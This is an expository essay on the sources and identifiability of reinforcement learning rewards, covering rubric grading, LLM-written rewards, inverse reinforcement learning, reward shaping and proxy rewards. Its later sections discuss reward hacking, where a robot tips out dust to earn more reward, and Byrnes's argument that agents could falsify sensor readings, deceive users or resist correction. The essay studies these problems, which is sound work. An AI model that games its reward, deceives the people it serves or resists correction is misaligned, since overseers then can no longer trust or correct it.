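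People can help define a reward without knowing it. Mathewson describes a 2022 project in which researchers trained a model on YouTube videos of the game Minecraft and their transcripts. The model scores how well a 16-frame clip matches a written goal, and that score is the agent's reward. The narrators supplied the link between words and pictures, but the researchers still supplied the goals, which they got partly from human brainstorming and partly from the language model GPT-3.

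### Automatic checks and rubrics

When a program can check an answer, a person does not need to judge each output. The environments that Luo and colleagues list for language models include school mathematics problems, formal proofs and real software repairs. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a typical set of rules for assigning reward. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, and a program compared it with the known answer. For programming, a compiler ran the code on prepared test cases. The model received a second reward for laying out its reasoning in the required form. The developers avoided learned reward models at this stage because they found them open to exploitation during large-scale training.

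The check is narrow, since a matching final answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound, and code that passes its tests may still fail on other inputs. A proof checker is stricter because it verifies every step, but it can't establish that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. In each case, people chose the problems and decided what counted as a solution. DeepSeek's developers returned to reward models later in training, for requests where no rule could check whether a reply was helpful or harmless.

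Rubrics extend checking to some of those requests. A rubric breaks a good answer into separate criteria, and another language model grades the answer on each one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to medical and scientific questions, using language models to draft the criteria from expert reference answers. In one of its methods, the reward is the combined weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the combined weight of all the criteria.

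Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has three criteria. Advising emergency care has a weight of 3, asking about current medicines has a weight of 2, and using plain language has a weight of 1. An answer that meets only the first criterion scores 3/6, and so does one that meets only the other two. Whoever set the weights has therefore already made the medical judgement that these two answers are equally good.

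The grader can also be wrong about whether an answer meets a criterion. In *WATERFALL*, Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues (2026) asked a model that handles both images and text to score an agent's progress in a small game. In one of the three versions they tried, the grader had a rubric with inside information about the task. The best agreement with true progress across the three was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They also estimated that grading this way throughout 10 million steps of training would cost about $81,700. A detailed rubric therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate score, though graders may do better on written answers.

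### Measurements of the world

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want agents to depend less on human judgement and propose basing reward on the consequences of their actions. When people grade an answer or a plan before anyone has tried it, the agent can't earn credit for an idea that is better than the graders realise. Many measurable quantities could provide reward instead, such as costs, exam results, energy use and crop yields. Human reports can also count if they describe an effect. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report how it tasted, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

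One proposal is to base the reward on different measurements depending on the user's goal. If a user asked for help getting fitter, the reward could combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. A neural network would select and combine the signals, and the user's feedback would adjust the network. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of learning from measurements.

The measurements are facts, but the reward also depends on a choice about how to weigh them. Suppose that one exercise plan adds 2,000 steps a day and another adds 40 minutes of sleep. If the reward is 1 for every 1,000 steps and 1 for every 30 minutes of sleep, the first plan gets 2 and the second about 1.3. If the reward is instead 1 for every 15 minutes of sleep, the second plan gets about 2.7 and ranks first. More accurate trackers would improve the measurements without showing which weighting is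 right. Medical research could show how steps and sleep affect a person's lifespan, but the user would still have to decide how much they value a longer life compared with things like free evenings.

In Silver and Sutton's scheme, the user's feedback determines this choice. The feedback is itself a measurement, and someone has to decide whose feedback to collect and when. The timing matters because a user may like a plan on Monday and regret it by Friday.

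In his reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) accepts that powerful future AI may well learn from experience, but argues that this kind of reward would produce an agent with no concern for people. An agent rewarded for fitness tracker readings could gain by falsifying them, and one rewarded for the user's approval could gain by deceiving the user.

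Silver and Sutton's essay already contains part of an answer to Byrnes's objection. They expect people to notice when a reward function is having bad effects and to correct it step by step. For instance, people would grow concerned about an agent that maximised the number of paperclips and change its reward long before it had used up the Earth's resources. This reasonably describes how designers repaired the Gran Turismo reward, where the fault was visible on the track. But Byrnes's objection is about agents capable enough to hide the fault or resist the correction. For those agents, the proposal relies on people keeping control of the reward, which better measurements would not ensure.

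### Rewards written by language models

Language models can also write the code that computes the reward, though in most such systems people still state the goal. Among the earlier systems that Triantafyllidis and colleagues describe, Text2Reward turns a written goal into reward code, and Eureka repeatedly revises its code using a description of the task and a measure of how well the trained agent did. The model does the trial and error that a designer would otherwise do, using a standard of success that a person supplies.

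*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats the rewards that a language model writes as hypotheses to test. It copies a partly trained agent, trains each copy briefly on a different candidate reward, and compares the copies on a common measure such as success rate. Early in training the comparison is unreliable, because a weak agent rarely reaches the situations where the candidates differ.

The best reward also changed as the agent improved. In one experiment with three structured rewards, a simulated robot arm had to open a cabinet. Agents that trained from the start on a reward faithful to the task ended with a success rate of about 2%. Agents that first trained briefly on a reward with more frequent feedback, then switched to the faithful one, reached about 16%. Wu and colleagues ran each version only eight times and the results varied a lot, so the exact gain is uncertain. When a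 language model wrote the candidate rewards, the best schedule differed from one set to another. Similarly, in the Fish-or-Bait experiment, the best reward depended on how long the agent had to learn. In both cases, the researchers could tell which reward was better only because they had a separate measure of success.

Triantafyllidis and colleagues removed that measure from the design process. Their system, WATERFALL, starts with ten reward programs written by a language model. The model is given only the variables that the agent itself can observe and the actions it can take, with no description of the task. The prompts use ten different personas to keep the programs from being too alike.

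The system trains an agent on each program and records images of its behavior. A vision model compares the recordings two at a time in a tournament that, like some chess tournaments, pairs competitors with similar scores. The vision model is not given success rates or the game's hidden reward. Another model then reads each program, its history and the tournament results, and decides whether to keep the program, revise it, drop it or declare the task complete.

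The test environments were puzzles with hidden steps. In one, the agent has to find a key and unlock the room that contains a chest. In another, a robot arm has to press a button to uncover a second button, then press that one to complete the task. In the versions where agents discovered the steps only by exploring, WATERFALL's agents achieved higher returns than those of the rival systems, most of which had received a description of the goal. The rivals also had an advantage in the comparison, because Triantafyllidis and colleagues used the true success rate to pick each rival's best candidate.

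In a separate test, the vision model preferred the more successful agent in 169 of 180 comparisons when it saw three episodes from each. With a single episode, it put a successful agent first in only 16 of 30 trials. The system declared a task complete 11 times. In 10 of those cases, at least 80% of the training runs went on to succeed in half or more of their recent episodes.

### Whether people are still the source

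Mathewson wrote in 2024 that human judgement had defined the reward in every reinforcement learning environment he knew of. If this claim means that a person chooses the goal for each agent, WATERFALL is a counterexample, because no person wrote its reward code, named its goal or ranked its agents.

A weaker version of the thesis still holds. The judge could recognise success because it had learned in training what people usually do with keys, doors and buttons. Triantafyllidis and colleagues claim that their system uses minimal knowledge of the task, not zero, and that its visual judgements rely on what the models learned beforehand. People also designed the puzzles around objects that suggest a goal. A judge trained on human pictures and text may be much worse at identifying the goal in a world of unfamiliar shapes. The experiments don't include such a world, so they can't show how much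 the method depends on familiar objects.

Mathewson also argues more broadly that even if agents evolved their own rewards or set rewards for one another, people would still decide whether the resulting behaviour was intelligent or meaningful. But judging behaviour doesn't make people the source of the reward behind it. People can judge whether a rat behaves intelligently even though its liking for salt comes from evolution. Mathewson allows that some form of reinforcement learning probably existed before humans, and he answers "perhaps, but not necessarily" when asked whether rewards will always come from people.

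His thesis is more useful as a reason to ask which people are involved. For board games, they were game designers and researchers. For Gran Turismo, they included racing experts, and for reward models they may be many paid raters with no special knowledge. For a system like WATERFALL, they are the unknown people who produced the models' training data, none of whom agreed to set a goal for a robot arm. Mathewson points out that the people who design a reward and the people the agent affects may be entirely different groups.

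When a model chooses the objective, it is still a choice rather than a discovery about the environment. An agent that opens the cover and presses the second button may be completing a task, testing what the buttons do, or trying to leave the cover open. Triantafyllidis and colleagues acknowledge that the same behaviour can fit several objectives, and their judge has to choose one based on the recordings.

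## Whether a reward function can be inferred from facts

WATERFALL's judge chose an objective for the robot arm by drawing on knowledge of what people usually do with buttons. Without that knowledge, the reward function can't be inferred from how the environment works, because every reward function is consistent with those facts. Observing how an agent behaves can rule out some reward functions, but only with an assumption about how the agent chooses.

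### The argument from transitions

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Transition probabilities specify what is likely to follow each action in each state.
2. One can attach any reward function to the same transition probabilities without contradiction.
3. What follows an action depends on the transition probabilities and not on the reward function.
4. Therefore, someone who observes only what follows each action cannot rule out any reward function, however long they watch.

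The second premise is true by the definition of a Markov decision process, as the two-state world showed by pairing one set of transitions with three reward functions. The third premise also follows from the definition, but it covers only the environment. An agent that has learned from a reward chooses its actions accordingly, so its choices may reveal something about the reward, but the argument does not include that evidence.

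The observed transitions are equally likely under every reward function, so they give no reason to favour one over another unless the observer already believes that certain environments go with certain rewards. Someone who finds a locked chest in a maze, for example, may expect a reward for opening it, but only because of what they already believed about chests.

An agent can infer its reward function from the rewards it observes, but only because a designer or natural selection has already put a reward in place. An agent that receives 0 in A and 1 in B soon knows which reward function it has, at least for the steps it has tried. It learns which rule produces its rewards but not whether the designer intended that rule, as in the earlier case of the faulty sensor.

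One could also count the device that produces the reward as part of the environment, so that the state includes a counter that reads 1 whenever the agent is in B. This only adds another fact about transitions. It doesn't determine whether 1 is better than 0, since an engineer could connect the same counter to an algorithm that learns to lower it. We can conclude that the agent learns to raise the number only if the description also includes the learning algorithm. A complete description of a machine, including its program, therefore determines its reward function, much as a complete description of a thermostat determines the temperature it is set to, though whether the reward function is the right one is a separate question.

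### Is and ought

The argument resembles one by the philosopher David Hume, who observed in 1739 that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Spizzirri (2026) writes in *The Specification Trap* that purely factual premises cannot entail a normative conclusion, so an argument from facts to norms needs a further premise, which can't come from facts alone.

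The argument from transitions has the same form as Hume's but a different subject. It concerns a mathematical model that defines the reward separately from the transitions, and it would still hold if the rewards were points in a board game. A reward function is also a fact about a program, for example that it assigns 1 to state B, rather than an "ought". Hume's question arises only when someone asks whether the program should assign that reward.

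For this reason, the argument doesn't refute the view that some facts fix values. Moral realists believe there are objective moral facts, and the naturalists among them believe these are the same general kind of facts that science studies. On their view, being good might turn out to be the same thing as, say, promoting well-being, just as water turned out to be H₂O. Logic alone doesn't lead from "the glass contains water" to "the glass contains H₂O", yet the second is true whenever the first is. A naturalist can likewise agree that the mathematics permits a reward of 1 for causing agony and still say this reward function is mistaken.

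Naturalists can also object that the labels A and B leave out the facts that matter. If someone is in agony in A and comfortable in B, a full description of the two states may already contain everything that makes B better. The argument from transitions shows only that the formalism alone doesn't imply that B is better. The claim that facts never fix values requires another premise, which realists reject.

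Spizzirri replies that realism, even if true, gives designers no method. Realists disagree radically about what the moral facts are, and a designer would still need some way to tell whether a system had tracked those facts or only a biased sample of human behaviour. He gives a similar answer to constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard, who hold that moral truths result from a rational procedure. A designer could try to encode the procedure instead of its results, but constructivists disagree about the procedure too, and data about behaviour can't show which version is right.

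These replies concern what designers can know, so they don't refute realism. Spizzirri grants that if realism is correct, the problem becomes one of estimation, and its difficulty is an open question. Disagreement among the theories also matters less than he suggests, because a designer could start from the many points where they agree, such as that needless agony is bad. But the designer would have to supply those points, because the transition probabilities don't include them.

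### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Behaviour is more promising evidence. Someone who watches a person walk past three cafés to reach a fourth learns something about what the person wants. Inverse reinforcement learning makes this kind of inference precise. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave algorithms for it. They take an environment without reward and behaviour assumed to be optimal, and return a reward function that would make the behaviour optimal.

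Ng and Russell suggest inferring a reward function to learn a skill from an expert or to find out what reward a natural system is maximising. A machine could copy the expert's actions directly, but a reward function is usually a shorter description of the task than a policy. It still applies when the machine has to work somewhere new or do better than the expert.

If the reward depends only on the state, a simple test shows whether a reward function fits the observed behavior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives the test from the Bellman optimality equation. In every state, the expected value of the next state must be at least as high under the observed action as under any other action. The current state's reward drops out of the comparison because the agent receives it whichever action it takes.

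Suppose an agent in the two-state world moves from A to B and stays there. Call the unknown rewards a and b, and let γ be 0.9. Under this policy, B is worth 10b and A is worth a + 9b. In both states, the agent chose the action that leads to B over the one that leads to A, so the test requires

10b ≥ a + 9b

which simplifies to b ≥ a. The behaviour has therefore achieved something that transitions could not, because it rules out a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. But it leaves every pair in which B's reward is at least as high as A's. The rewards could be 0 and 1, or 0 and 100. They could also both be 0, since every policy is then optimal. The lecturer Mario Martin points out that the all-zero function always passes, in slides that are also called *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Martin adds that observers usually see only a few examples of an expert's behaviour, not the whole policy).

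Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. More observations of the same kind do not solve it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward remains undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

To choose among the reward functions that fit the behaviour, Ng and Russell prefer the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. In the two-state world, if rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this gives −1 for A and 1 for B. The rule excludes the all-zero function, but the wide margin is the only reason to pick these values, since the behaviour supports them no more than it supports 0 for A and 1 for B.

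### The shaping theorem

If the reward can depend on where a step ends, the ambiguity is larger. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general way to change a reward function without changing which policies are optimal. Choose any function Φ (phi) that gives each state a number, called its potential. Then add to the reward for each transition the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

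R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the two-state world with rewards of 0 and 1, let Φ(A) be 0 and Φ(B) be 5. For a move from A to B, the new reward is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. The other steps work the same way:

| Step | Original reward | New reward | Part of the best policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | no |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 4.5 | yes |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| Move from B to A | 1 | −4 | no |

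Staying in B forever is now worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, and moving there from A is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. A now has a higher value than B, whereas the original values were 9 for A and 10 for B. The best policy is still to leave A and stay in B, because staying in A for one more step is worth 8.1 rather than 9, and leaving B is worth 4.1 rather than 5.

The added terms cancel along any path because each state's potential is added at the end of one step and subtracted at the start of the next. Only the starting state's potential is left, so the value of every state s falls by exactly Φ(s), as the lecture notes *Inverse RL* state. This loss is the same for all policies, so it can't affect which of them is best.

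The theorem also explains why the earlier bonus of 1 for every move led the agent to shuttle between the states. With a bonus based on a potential, an agent making a round trip from A earns an extra 4.5 going out and loses 5 coming back. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 4.5 and cancels the gain.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, this is the only kind of change that is safe without further assumptions about the environment. A designer who knows the environment can safely make other changes. In the two-state world, a fine of 50 for leaving B would not change the best policy, but the same fine could change it in a world where the best route passes through B.

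The theorem lets a designer add hints without changing the goal. It also means that an observer may see two agents behave identically even though their rewards are very different.

### What each kind of data can identify

Evidence about a reward function can also come from sources other than optimal behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what several kinds of data would leave undetermined, even in unlimited supply. In some of their cases, choices are noisy and "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that an agent or judge usually takes the better option but errs more often when the options are close in value.

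| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy | everything except which actions are best in each state |
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent | the potential, and how an action's reward is divided among the states it may lead to |
| The exact return of every possible full path from the start | the potential of states other than the starting ones, and rewards the agent can never reach |
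| Choices between lotteries over full paths | the unit of measurement, most of the potential, and rewards the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of path fragments of any length | only the rewards of impossible transitions |

Noise in an agent's behaviour is informative because the agent errs less often when an error would lose it more reward. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action with probability proportional to e raised to the power of the action's value. With rewards of 0 and 1 in the two-state world, such an agent in B would stay 71% of the time. With rewards of 0 and 100 it would almost always stay, and with no rewards it would stay half the time. An observer could therefore tell these three cases apart, which would not be possible from optimal behaviour. But if Φ modified the rewards of 0 and 1, the agent would still stay 71% of the time, because the values of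 the two actions would still differ by 0.9.

The observer also has to know how noisy the agent is. An agent with rewards of 0 and 1 behaves exactly like one with rewards of 0 and 100 that is 100 times less sensitive to differences in value.

The last row of the table is relevant to reward models, which use the same formula for noise. Their zero point is arbitrary when people compare only fragments of equal length. Skalse and colleagues assume that people can also compare fragments of different lengths, including a single step against nothing at all, which fixes the zero point. If people never made mistakes, the data would be less informative, because their choices would show the order of the fragments but not how far apart they are in reward.

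The remaining ambiguity often does no harm. Almost all the data sources that Skalse and colleagues studied are sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the same environment. The main exception is error-free comparisons, which reveal only the order of outcomes. That order isn't enough to choose between gambles, so relying on it can lead to the wrong policy when actions have uncertain results.

The ambiguity can become serious when the learned reward function is used in a new environment. Suppose that in training, "move" takes the agent from A to B only half the time and otherwise leaves it in A, and that the true reward for a step from A is 0 either way. A learning algorithm could instead assign a reward of 50 when the move fails and −50 when it succeeds. The average is still 0, so this reward function fits the training data perfectly. In a new environment where the move always succeeds,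 an agent with the learned reward would expect −50 for leaving A and would never go to B. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that the learned rewards can be practically anything where the two environments differ. They note that the result depends on letting the reward vary with the state in which the step ends.

All of these results depend on the data coming from the assumed process. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

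### Separating wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know how well a person plans. They represent the person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. The observer sees only the resulting policy and has to infer both R and p from it.

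The first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy. For each reward function, one can find a planner that turns it into the observed behaviour, if only a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. In the two-state world, all of the following explain an agent that moves to B and stays there:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 0 in A, 1 in B | finds the best policy |
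| 0 everywhere | follows a fixed habit and ignores the reward |
| 0 in A, −1 in B | reliably finds the worst policy |
| 1 for whatever the agent in fact does, 0 for anything else | looks only at the next reward |

Watching the agent in other environments doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to cover whatever the agent does there. The problem remains even if the observer can already predict the person's action in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. A machine serving such a person could do very badly, because whatever policy it chooses, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

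Scientists usually choose among competing explanations by preferring simpler ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule doesn't eliminate the habit and deliberate-failure explanations, although both look contrived. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that does this. The habit explanation consists of that program and a reward of zero, so it is almost as short as possible. The deliberate-failure explanation, which reverses the reward, is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so the two are about the same length.

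They also argue, without a proof, that the sensible explanation is longer than the habit, because it has to include a detailed account of human error. In one experiment, having people think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to specify such effects for each person. It would also have to settle what counts as an error, and judgements about this vary between cultures and people, and even with the order of the questions.

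A weakness of this argument is that the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour may itself work by planning how to get what the person wants. If so, the "habit" contains the real planner and the real reward, and one could look for them inside the program.

Armstrong and Mindermann's own example supports examining an agent's internal reasoning. Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money and think she probably will, judging by her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think she probably will, judging by his confidence. The two rewards are exact opposites, and both explain the call. If we could read Alice's thought process as a program, we would see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's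 manner.

But we would have to know that the part of the program labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. Nothing in a brain is labelled, so to identify the parts we would need some idea of what wants and beliefs look like.

Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of Hume's gap, with behaviour as the "is" and the person's reward function as the "ought". The comparison is loose, because what a person wants is a fact about them, whether or not they should get it. Inferring that fact from behaviour takes assumptions, but so does every inference from visible effects to hidden causes, in physics as much as in psychology. The comparison works better for deciding which of a person's actions are mistakes, since that involves a standard of how they ought to have chosen.

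### Adding environments, assumptions and questions

One way to reduce the ambiguity is to watch an agent in several environments. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, in which observing optimal behaviour under all possible transitions determines the reward except for its unit and zero point. How much this helps depends on what inputs the reward function can take.

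An observer can try to tell the agent with the modified reward from one with the original reward by swapping the two actions in A, so that "stay" leads to B and "move" leaves the agent in A. If the reward of 4.5 is for choosing "move" in A, the modified agent will choose it forever, which is worth 45, while the original agent will choose "stay" and go to B. The observer can then tell them apart. But if the 4.5 is for getting from A to B by any means, both agents will go to B, and by the shaping theorem they will also agree in every other environment with the same discount factor. In that case no experiment of this kind can distinguish them, but for the same reason it doesn't matter which reward the observer picks.

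Watching someone in several environments isn't enough to tell what they want from the mistakes they make. The observer also needs assumptions about human error. The usual assumption is that people choose well apart from random noise, but this fails when people repeat the same mistake. Suppose someone sets an alarm for six every night, then switches it off every morning and goes back to sleep. An observer who assumes that errors are random would have strong evidence both that this person wants to get up early and that they don't.

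Armstrong and Mindermann describe research that infers preferences together with particular biases, such as a tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. A model with this bias can explain the alarm with one set of rewards by treating what the person does in the morning as the mistake. A model in which the person overestimates how pleasant early mornings will be could instead treat what they do at night as the mistake. More data might show that one model predicts better. If both predict equally well, choosing between them requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which observation alone can't supply.

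They don't think this makes the task hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. A designer could try to give those assumptions to a machine.

A third response is to leave the machine uncertain about the reward function. In an assistance game, a person and a machine pursue the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine assigns probabilities to different reward functions and revises them as it watches the person, asks questions and receives corrections. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others introduced the approach in 2016, and Russell has made it the basis of a proposal for AI systems that accept correction.

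The two-state world shows why a machine that is uncertain about the reward would ask the person. Suppose the machine starts in A and assigns equal probability to the person valuing only time in B and only time in A, with a reward of 1 per step. Staying in A forever and going to B at once each have an expected value of 5. Spending one step in A to ask, then acting on a truthful answer, has an expected value of about 9.05. A machine already certain that the person values B would not ask, because going there at once is worth 9 and asking first is worth only 8.1.

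The calculation also depends on what the machine assumes at the start. If it gives zero probability to the person's real reward function, no answer from the person can lead the machine to it. If it assumes that people say the opposite of what they want, it will do the opposite of every request, as in the reversed explanation. An assistance game therefore lets the machine learn a great deal, but only within the limits of its designers' assumptions about which rewards are possible and how people express them.

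### Whether the assumptions close the gap

Spizzirri's verdict on assistance games is that they relocate Hume's gap and don't cross it. The designer assumes that a person's values take the form of a utility function, which he calls a normative commitment disguised as a modelling choice. He makes the same complaint about inverse reinforcement learning. (His wider argument concerns specifications of value that stop updating.)

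He is clearly right that even a perfect inference would show only what a person wants. To conclude that the machine ought to bring it about, we also need the premise that machines should do what people want, or some restricted version of it, and no amount of evidence about behaviour can establish either. Most people would reject the unrestricted version in cases where the person wants to hurt someone.

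But moving the gap can be progress. With a method of inference, designers still have to defend a few general premises, such as whose wants count and what counts as a mistake, but they can infer the rest from observation instead of deciding the reward of every transition themselves. People can examine and dispute a short list of premises more easily than a table of millions of rewards.

Spizzirri also understates how much behaviour can show. He notes that someone who chooses one option over another may be expressing a deep commitment or a passing whim, or may have misunderstood the options, and he claims that no further behavioural data could resolve the ambiguity. But some data could, such as whether the choice changes when a researcher explains the options again or repeats the question a month later. These tests rely on assumptions about people, but the assumptions are mostly factual.

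Spizzirri's objection to utility functions rests on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, an assistance game has no true utility function to discover. The game makes the machine uncertain about which utility function a person has, but still assumes that the person has one. The criticism is sound up to this point, and it is the same problem with completeness that the reward hypothesis faces. But Spizzirri goes too far in claiming that Berlin shows the assumption to be false, because Berlin's view, though influential, is contested.

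A designer who accepts Berlin's view could let the machine keep several objectives and leave some options unranked. Spizzirri answers that the machine must still act, and will then have to apply hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time. He thinks an arbitrary choice abandons the claim to follow human values. That doesn't follow for incomparable options, because if there is no correct weighting, as he says, picking either option doesn't violate one.

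Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, offer a more precise way to locate the normative premise. They match categories that philosophers use to analyse all kinds of norms, such as good and bad or right and wrong, to the parts of reinforcement learning. Each label is relative to a reward function. An action in a given state is locally good if its reward is positive, locally bad if its reward is negative, and right if it belongs to an optimal policy.

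Under this mapping, moving from A to B in the shaping example is neutral by the original reward, and leaving B is good but wrong. Adding the potential makes moving to B good and leaving B bad, but doesn't change which actions are right. So an observer who assumes that the agent is optimal can learn something from its behaviour about which actions are right by the agent's own reward, but can't tell which are locally good.

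An action that is right relative to some reward function need not be morally right. If the reward function represents the agent's interests, the right action is the prudent one for that agent. Knoks and Slavkovik argue that morality needs its own reward function, because what is best for an agent can be morally bad. They apply this to the Cake or Death problem, from a 2016 paper by Abel and two co-authors, in which the agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. The best policy is to ask a companion first, which helps the agent find out which reward function applies but can't make a bad one acceptable. In one of the two cases, the supposedly true ethical utility function gives a reward of 3 for the killing, so by the model's logic killing the three people would be morally right.

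Knoks and Slavkovik raise a related difficulty about a system that used inverse reinforcement learning to teach ethical constraints. Its designers trained an agent to play Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats dots and can sometimes eat ghosts for extra points. The designers inferred a reward function from demonstrations in which the player avoided eating ghosts. The function penalised eating ghosts, as intended, but it also rewarded eating dots, because the demonstrators were trying to do well in the game. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for calling the resulting policy moral, since the inferred reward mixes the ethical constraint with the aim of the game. The demonstrations don't show which part is which, so someone who already knows that eating ghosts is the moral issue has to separate them.

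## How a reward function departs from what was intended

An agent trained on the reward function inferred from the Pac-Man demonstrations has the wrong target from the start, because this proxy reward differs from the intended reward. Training can also fail later, and separately, if the agent comes to pursue something other than the proxy reward.

OpenAI's boat illustrates the gap between intended and proxy reward. Circling in the lagoon earned more points than finishing the race, so the learning worked correctly, and a better reward would have helped. By contrast, an agent might have a perfect reward for reaching the exit of a maze and still learn to head for a lamp, if the lamp hung over the exit in every training maze. The designer would then need to place the lamp elsewhere in some of the training mazes.

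### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define when a proxy reward can mislead. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns of a policy under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward function and the intended one form a hackable pair if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy return and lowers the intended return. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and improving the proxy return can never reduce the intended return.

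Suppose a designer wants a robot to leave a room clean and rewards it for the dust it picks up. The robot has three possible policies:

| Policy | Intended return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the whole room | 10 | 6 |
| Clean most of the room | 8 | 5 |
| Tip out the dust and pick it up again | 1 | 9 |

The proxy ranks the first two policies correctly, so a robot limited to these will improve by both measures as it learns. If it then learns to tip out the dust, its proxy return rises from 6 to 9 while its intended return falls from 10 to 1. A designer who had tested the reward only on robots that never learned to do this would have seen both measures rank the policies the same way.

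A proxy can leave things out safely. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Ignoring differences in importance can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, a proxy that values them equally prefers the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, to the kitchen alone, worth 3.

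These safe cases disappear once the robot can choose between policies at random. Suppose the designer replaces the dust reward with one that gives the three policies in the table returns of 6, 6 and 2. This proxy gives cleaning all of the room the same return as cleaning most of it, but it never reverses the intended order of the three policies. A robot that cleans the whole room 90% of the time and tips out the dust the other 10% has an intended return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 and a proxy return of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6. Always cleaning most of the room has a lower intended return, 8, but a higher proxy return, 6. Training on the proxy could therefore replace the better policy with the worse one.

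The same argument works in general. If two reward functions never conflict, they must share a best policy and a worst one. Under each reward function, every other policy is worth as much as some random mixture of these two. By the intended reward, cleaning most of the room is worth as much as a mixture that picks the best policy 78% of the time. By the proxy, it is worth as much as picking the best policy every time. Any mixture between 78% and 100% is therefore better than cleaning most of the room by the intended reward, but worse by the proxy. Two reward functions avoid such conflicts only if they give the same percentage for every policy, which means that they rank all policies identically.

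This proof covers policies that choose at random once, at the beginning. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that choose each action at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Two reward functions are unhackable over all these policies only if they rank the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Doubling every reward or adding a shaping potential is therefore safe, but leaving out even a minor part of what the designer wants is not. The result still holds when restricted to nearly optimal policies or to policies that rarely act at random. For a finite list of policies, however, there is always a safe proxy that ranks them differently.

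The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because a trivial reversal counts the same under it as a disastrous one. It also doesn't establish whether training will find the bad policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge both points, so their conclusion that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized" is too strong. Finding out how much harm a proxy does in practice takes experiments. Skalse and colleagues cite some by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

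### Optimising a reward model too far

Reward models are proxies for human judgement, and researchers have measured how quickly they fail. Measuring the intended reward takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 comparisons between answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the language model's answers with the gold model.

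They optimised the proxy score using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. They called this decline in the gold score over-optimisation.

The amount of optimisation needs a measure too. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from where they started. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold scores followed two simple formulas:

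- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

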